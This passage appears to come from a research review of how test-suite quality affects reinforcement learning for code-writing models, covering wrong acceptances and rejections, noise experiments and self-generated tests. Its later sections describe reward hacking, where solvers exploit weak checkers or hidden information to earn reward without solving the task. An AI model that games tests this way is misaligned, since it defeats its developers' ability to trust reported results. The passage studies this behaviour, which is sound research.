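| Tests used in training | Tests per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.8 |
| Before revision | 10.8 | 46.6 |
| After round 1 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
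| After round 2 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| After round 3 | 35.0 | 49.0 |

The unrevised tests, which are close to what AceCoder's approach would produce, accounted for 1.8 points of the 4.2-point gain. The revisions added the other 2.4 points, though some of that may be due to extra training problems, since the final set has 15% more than the first.

The falling pass rate is weaker evidence because it could come from harder tests that catch more wrong programs or from unsound tests that reject correct ones. The filter removes an unsound test that almost every program fails, but it would keep one that matches a mistake shared by 20% of the programs. It would also discard a sound test if only 5% of the programs were right. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the tests are correct. Their case rests on the benchmark scores, which don't depend on these tests.

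### Better and worse tests for the same tasks

Other researchers have trained the same solver twice, on the same or similar problems, changing only the tests. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved in one attempt.

| Solver | Problems | Weaker tests | Better tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 105 problems | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
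| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

The first row comes from He and colleagues, who trained a solver on about 5,000 problems with either the tests in the TACO dataset or their own tests. The solver solved 38.5% of the benchmark problems before training, so training with the TACO tests made it slightly worse. The benchmark is so small that these differences amount to two or three problems. The difference was larger when the solver had ten attempts, with 57.1% solved after training with the TACO tests and 64.8% after training with their own tests.

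The TACO and HardTests suites both take their expected outputs from trusted programs, so the gain from HardTests comes mainly from better inputs. On the hardest problems, only 17.8% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the TACO tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed the HardTests suites. A solver of that strength trained with the TACO tests would get most of its rewards on the hardest problems for wrong programs. Many of these are too slow. Among all wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by models failed because of their running time, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

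The other rows come from *CodeContests+*, which found that about a third of the test inputs in the original CodeContests dataset broke the rules of their problem. For more than 4,000 problems, the original tests rejected nearly all correct programs, which makes those problems useless for training. The better tests improved the solver at every level of difficulty, though by less than three points. *CodeContests-O* also reports gains at every level and credits the quality of the tests more than their number. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that many of the tests in *CodeContests+* resemble one another, which limits their value as a reward.

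Better tests do not always produce a better solver. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the benchmark's original tests (about three per task) or the extra tests from MBPP+ (roughly 105 per task), with five runs of 400 steps for each. The average training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but most of that gap did not reflect a better solver. On 292 new tasks, the solver trained with the extra tests was ahead by only 0.2 points, and the data are hard to reconcile with a gap of more than about 0.75.

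One reason may be that the training had little effect. Both versions improved by less than three points on new tasks, so there was little room for a difference between them. Zhang also found that the original tests mostly rewarded mistakes the model was already making. These mistakes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model produced most of the same wrong outputs. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, about 48% were definitely wrong, while most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests or the time limit. Zhang makes no claim about larger solvers or longer runs.

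Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce wrong rewards. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs per task and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On the tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs later rewarded failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The check takes little compute, but it needs a second, better set of tests.

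### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct programs that it rejects. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a correct program earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference, which is all that the solver can learn from, is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Perfect tests have a J of 1. At 0, correct and wrong programs earn the same, and below 0 the wrong ones earn more.

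*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems while flipping some of the test verdicts at random. Gupta and Joshi (2026) summarize the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. The solver learned more slowly as J fell toward 0, learned nothing at 0 and got worse below it. After training with correct verdicts, it solved 20.8% of problems. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances.

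A calculation suggests why wrong acceptances cost more at the same J. Suppose that 20% of a solver's programs are correct.

| | Mostly wrong rejections | Mostly wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 10% | 60% |
| J | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Programs that earn a reward | 16% | 66% |
| Rewarded programs that are correct | 50% | 27% |

In the second case, nearly three quarters of the rewards go to wrong programs. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is larger in that case. The average score difference between a correct and a wrong program is about 0.82 in the first case and 0.63 in the second.

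Solvers tolerate random errors in the reward fairly well. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and drew new random errors throughout training. With error rates of up to 20%, the average result stayed within one percentage point of the result without errors, and at 30% within about two, though the uncertainty ranges allow for larger losses.

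Errors in generated tests are seldom random, and J can be negative on some tasks even when the average is good. In the cinema example, the suite with the wrong test for age 18 rejects every correct program and accepts two of the six wrong ones, so J is about −0.33. The same thing happens whenever the solver and the test writer share a misunderstanding, because only programs that contain the mistake then earn the reward.

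Wrong rejections can also teach the solver something false. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a test that requires an error message to have the exact wording the project's developers chose. If the task description doesn't mention that wording, a few attempts may still match it by chance, and training then favors them over equally good fixes that word the message differently.

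Generated tests may reject correct code more often than they accept incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a model wrote new tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. They also caution that the evidence on training is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were in mathematics.

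### Learning the tests instead of the task

Training makes a solver better at earning the reward, which it can sometimes do by passing the tests without solving the task. This is *reward hacking*, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats as a special case of wrong acceptance. Ordinary wrong acceptances happen because the tests check too little, whereas in reward hacking the model actively exploits a weakness, such as access to information that should have been hidden from it.

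The tests' initial error rate is a poor guide to this danger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied it with arithmetic problems and deliberately faulty checkers. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number, whether too high or too low. When the researchers limited this to errors in one direction, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the solver ended up worse, probably because it learned to guess consistently too high or too low. In another experiment, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, a checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The solver trained with it got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate checker.

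Zhang looked for signs of reward hacking in the small solvers trained on weak tests and found none. The incorrect programs that passed looked like genuine attempts to solve the problem, and the most persistent mistake appeared in 55 different programs. A stronger solver has a better chance of finding a weakness in the tests that earns reward every time.

### Keeping generated tests out of the solver's reward

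Test Cases Scaling, CURE's main training and CoVer reward the solver only for passing trusted tests. These methods already need trusted tests to train the test writer, so using them for the solver requires no additional tests.

Generated tests are also least accurate when such training begins. Before CURE's training, 27.8% of the tests that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated on LiveBench were correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, a correct program would pass four generated tests about 0.6% of the time. The programs most likely to earn the reward would be those that made the same mistakes as the tests.

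The problem could get worse during training, because a model that writes both the programs and the tests would be learning from its own judgments of what is correct. Researchers have tried a similar reward on math problems, counting a model's most common answer as the right one. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

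The experiments in which generated tests worked as a reward avoided this loop. In CURE's label-free run and in the ATGen experiment, the test writer finished training before the solver started. EvolveCoder's tests came partly from the mistakes of seven other models. Code-A1 trains the test writer and solver together, but it corrects the generated tests with a reference solution.

A small amount of trusted data may be enough to keep such training stable. In another of the mathematics experiments, researchers prevented the collapse by obtaining correct answers for a selected 20% of the problems, but answers for a random 20% did not prevent it.
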